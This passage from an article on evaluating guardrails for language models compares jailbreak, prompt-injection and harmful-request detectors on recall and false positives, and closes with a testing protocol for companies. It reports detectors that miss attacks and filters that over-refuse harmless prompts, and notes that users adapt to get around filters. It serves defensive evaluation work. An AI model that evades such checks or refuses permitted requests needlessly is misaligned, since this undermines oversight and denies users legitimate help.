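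Many of those false alarms came from the reviewer's threshold, which Lan and colleagues set to avoid missing attacks. At that setting, GPT-5.5 flagged 98.6% of the harmless prompts in the calibration data. The detectors were also confident when they were wrong. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of about 1%, so a rule that refers only prompts with middling scores would rarely refer them. The exact percentages depend on an unusual mix of prompts, with 86% of the attacks from one benchmark, but a company can check whether its own detectors give very low scores to the attacks they miss before it relies on referral.

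### The audit's checklist

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turn their findings into ten things that an evaluation should report or release. In shortened form, they are:

1. how many prompts received each action, and which actions count as detections
2. the share of prompts referred and the precision of denials
3. where the test prompts came from, with results for each source
4. the score of a simple rule that reads only templates or other traces of how the test set was made
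5. which original each altered prompt came from, with results for both
6. duplicates and overlap with the detector's own examples, with results after removing them
7. evidence that each component was the intended one and received the intended input
8. whether earlier requests affect later decisions
9. the score and thresholds behind every decision
10. how the developers chose the operating point, and on which data.

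Most of these take almost no effort if the software already keeps a record for each prompt. The fourth is especially useful because it can show in an afternoon that a test set is worthless.

### Comparisons of products

Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, compared seven security tools with GPT-3.5-Turbo on 500 prompts, 379 of them malicious. They ran most of the tests twice, once with the prompt alone and once with the application's instructions before it. The table shows results for four of the tools and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

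| Tool | Recall, prompt alone | False positives, prompt alone | Recall, with instructions | False positives, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93.9% | 43.8% | 98.9% | 85.9% |
| LLM Guard | 60.4% | 12.3% | 56.2% | 36.3% |
| Vigil | 51.6% | 9.0% | 41.6% | 4.1% |
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% | 5.7% | 70.9% | 14.0% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% | 6.6% | 48.0% | 7.4% |

GPT-3.5 had the highest accuracy (84.8%) when tested on prompts alone, but it flagged almost half of the harmless ones. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a filter that flagged every prompt would score 75.8%. Adding the application's instructions to the prompts nearly tripled LLM Guard's false-positive rate and halved Vigil's, so a company should test a filter on exactly the text it will receive in use.

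Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested 15 defences in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*. They trained some small classifiers and tested them on data from the training sources and from new ones. The best, based on the language model DeBERTa, had a recall of 96.3% and a precision of 97.8% on the training sources. On new sources, recall fell to 91.0% and precision to 53.3%.

Precision dropped for two reasons. Attacks made up 16% of the familiar test set but 3.5% of the new one, and the published figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%. Either change alone would have left precision at roughly 86% to 89%.

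The small classifier still did better on new sources than the much larger Llama Guard 2, which had a recall of 49.7% and a precision of 45.3%. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that small classifiers may be good enough, or that public test sets may be too narrow to show the advantages of larger models. The defences' memory use ranged from 91 megabytes to 26 gigabytes.

Both comparisons are now mainly useful for their methods, since newer versions have replaced most of the models. A later one, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, covers 33 systems from 17 developers. Some of the main results are:

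| Task | System | Detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Prompt injections | Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% |

Lakera Guard's false-positive rate is 5.7% in one comparison and 81.9% in another. The product has probably changed since 2025, but the definition of a false positive matters more to this difference. Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into jailbreak wrappers and still count them as harmless, because they want to test whether a system recognises harmful intent. A company that wants to stop every jailbreak attempt, whatever the request inside, would count many of these false positives as correct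 detections.

Qwen3Guard flagged 0.0% of 300 harmless prompts, all chosen to be unambiguous. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate on such prompts could be as high as 1%. Ordinary traffic contains more doubtful cases. Depending on the version, *PGuard* flags an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of prompts in collections of real traffic presumed harmless.

Test prompts written by a language model can favour other models from the same family. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model came first with about 97%, and a Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. After another model paraphrased them, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

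Published results for the same guard sometimes conflict. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the ShieldGemma models mostly raised false alarms. Hu found the opposite for the 9-billion-parameter version, which raised false alarms on 3.8% of safe items and missed 50.2% of harmful ones. Different test items could explain part of the difference, but Hu's result adds to the doubts about how Wu and colleagues ran ShieldGemma.

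### Results with the language model included

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured what filters add to models that can already refuse. They wrote 1,100 dangerous medical questions, such as how to poison someone undetected, and had a GPT-5 model judge the answers. One score is the share of answers with unsafe content. Another, safe helpfulness, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher for answers that withhold the dangerous details but give useful guidance, such as where to get help.

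| Model | Filter | Unsafe answers | Safe helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 1.6% | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenAI moderation | 1.6% | 50.8 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | None | 61.8% | 37.6 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.1% | 1.3 |

OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46% of the dangerous questions but didn't reduce Llama 3.1's rate of unsafe answers. It evidently blocked questions that Llama 3.1 would have handled safely and passed most of those that it answered unsafely. Llama Guard blocked 98.6% of the questions. With Llama 3.1, this prevented only about 17 unsafe answers in 1,100 and replaced many good refusals with a bare refusal message. With OpenBioLLM, a medical model with weak safety training, it prevented about 680.

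Helpfulness collapses mainly because the fixed refusal message offers no guidance and therefore scores zero. A company could fix much of this with a better message, or by sending suspected self-harm questions to a model it has tested on them. The main lesson is that a filter's value depends on the model behind it.

Some of the study's detection figures are unreliable. Llama Guard's false-positive rate on harmless medical questions is 7.4% in the main results and 6.4% in the appendix, and ShieldGemma's is 5.3% in one place and 1.3% in the other. The scores for unsafe answers have better support, since the judge agreed with human annotators on 91% of 200 answers.

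Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a filter in front of a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, returns a probability as its answer to a question that the developer writes. They used 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones from XSTest, and compared three configurations:

- no filter
- an input filter that blocks prompts with a score of at least 0.50
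- a tiered filter that blocks prompts scoring at least 0.90, passes those below 0.30, and has Jev check the model's answer to anything in between.

The last two rows of the table show what happened when they adjusted both filters to refuse the same share of harmless prompts.

| Configuration | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
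| Input filter | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Tiered filter | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Input filter, adjusted | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Tiered filter, adjusted | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

At the original settings, the tiered filter refused fewer harmless prompts mainly because its blocking threshold was higher. When both filters were set to refuse 4.0% of harmless prompts, checking answers lowered the share of harmful prompts that received an answer by less than one percentage point. That gain is uncertain because Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose the thresholds using the same prompts on which they compared the filters.

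They also chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, allowing refusals of at most 10% of harmless prompts, and tested them on the rest. In that test, both filters refused 14% of harmless prompts and answered 2.8% of harmful ones. The selected tiered filter didn't check any answers. The test had only 100 harmless prompts, so the figures are rough, but exceeding the limit on new prompts is typical when thresholds are tuned on a small set.

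For the answer check, Jev was given the answer without the question. One of the researchers read the 13 answers it had blocked and found that six were safe. The input filter had wrongly blocked "What is suicide?", but the tiered filter correctly let the answer through. Both filters blocked a question about choking an opponent in judo.

Responses counted as answers are also not always harmful. In a sample of 40 harmful prompts that the software counted as answered by the unfiltered model, 34 responses contained harmful material. The other six were refusals or harmless replies that the software had misclassified.

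Jev's results don't carry over to other tasks either. It blocked 97% of the harmful prompts here at a threshold of 0.50, but it missed 65% of injection attacks at the same threshold in the eBay study by Lan and colleagues.

### Labels, languages, delay and drift

Wrong labels distort results most when the thing to detect is rare. If annotators wrongly marked 0.1% of the harmless prompts in the million-prompt example as containing a credential, they would add 999 false cases to the 1,000 real ones, and a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of only 50%. Evaluators should therefore check the labels of apparent misses and false alarms before changing a threshold. One of the eight CASCADE false alarms was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, which the test set had labelled harmless. As with personal data, some disagreements are about the definition and need a written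 rule.

A system's results in one language are a poor guide to its results in another. CASCADE's test set is mostly English, and Cisco's detector for personal data found far fewer identifiers in Hindi and Telugu than in English. A company should report results separately for each language its staff use, because poor results in a language with 2% of the traffic hardly affect the average.

Average delay is similarly uninformative. With its review model, CASCADE had a median delay of 34 milliseconds, a mean of 834 and a 95th percentile of 3,266. Most requests would have no noticeable delay, but one in twenty would take more than three seconds. These figures come from processing one request at a time, so they don't show how long people would wait when many send prompts at once.

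A system's error rates change even if nobody edits its rules, because providers introduce new key formats, staff start using AI for new tasks, and vendors update their models. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber handles this for customer-facing agents. The software uses lists of permitted and forbidden kinds of request to check whether a message fits an agent's purpose. It runs in shadow mode on live traffic, and the team adds legitimate requests that the lists missed. On the team's own benchmark, the system approved 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked, compared with 25.0% for a general guard. Testing a system updated this way requires new prompts each time, because the lists already include corrections for earlier mistakes.

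Users adapt to a filter once they learn what it blocks, so its recall is usually higher on a fixed test set than against people trying to get around it.

### A test protocol

A company can run a useful evaluation without a research team. The main difficulty is estimating recall for rare events. In the example with a million prompts and a 1% false-positive rate, the detector misses 50 credentials among 989,060 unflagged prompts. Someone who read 5,000 of those prompts at random would probably find none of the credentials. The company therefore needs one set of prompts from ordinary traffic to measure false alarms and another with planted cases to measure recall. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports 73% precision and 69% recall for its own guardrail, but notes that these figures come from deliberately difficult prompts and don't predict performance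 on real traffic.

1. Write down what counts as a detection on each dimension and which action is right for each combination. Have two people label the same 300 prompts, and clarify the definitions where they disagree.
2. Take 30,000 recent prompts at random, with the same access limits as for the prompt log. Run all the detectors and label every prompt that any of them flags. Four independent detectors with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 1,200, or 20 hours of work at a minute each.
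3. Plant at least 400 fake cases per dimension in copies of real prompts, covering every important type and language. Put similar but harmless strings into other copies. If a detector catches 380 of 400, its recall on such cases is probably between 92% and 97%. Also read some prompts that scored just below the threshold, because planted cases include only what the team thought of.
4. Divide both sets into a part for tuning and a part for the final test, keeping duplicates and altered copies of a prompt together. Choose the thresholds on the tuning part and don't change them afterwards.
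5. Run the final test through the complete system with its production settings, including the policy test cases for conflicting rules. Count every action separately, and record the scores, thresholds and matching rule for each prompt. Run it again in a different order and investigate any decision that changes.
6. Take 300 prompts that the system altered or denied and 300 that it allowed. Generate answers with and without the filter, using a model that the company is allowed to send the originals to. Have people rate the answers for harm and usefulness without knowing which is which.
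7. Measure delay at the busiest expected level of traffic, and report the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles, and the share of checks that time out.
8. Run the system in shadow mode before enforcing uncertain rules. Repeat the planted tests after every change to a model, threshold or rule, and label a fresh sample of ordinary prompts every few months.
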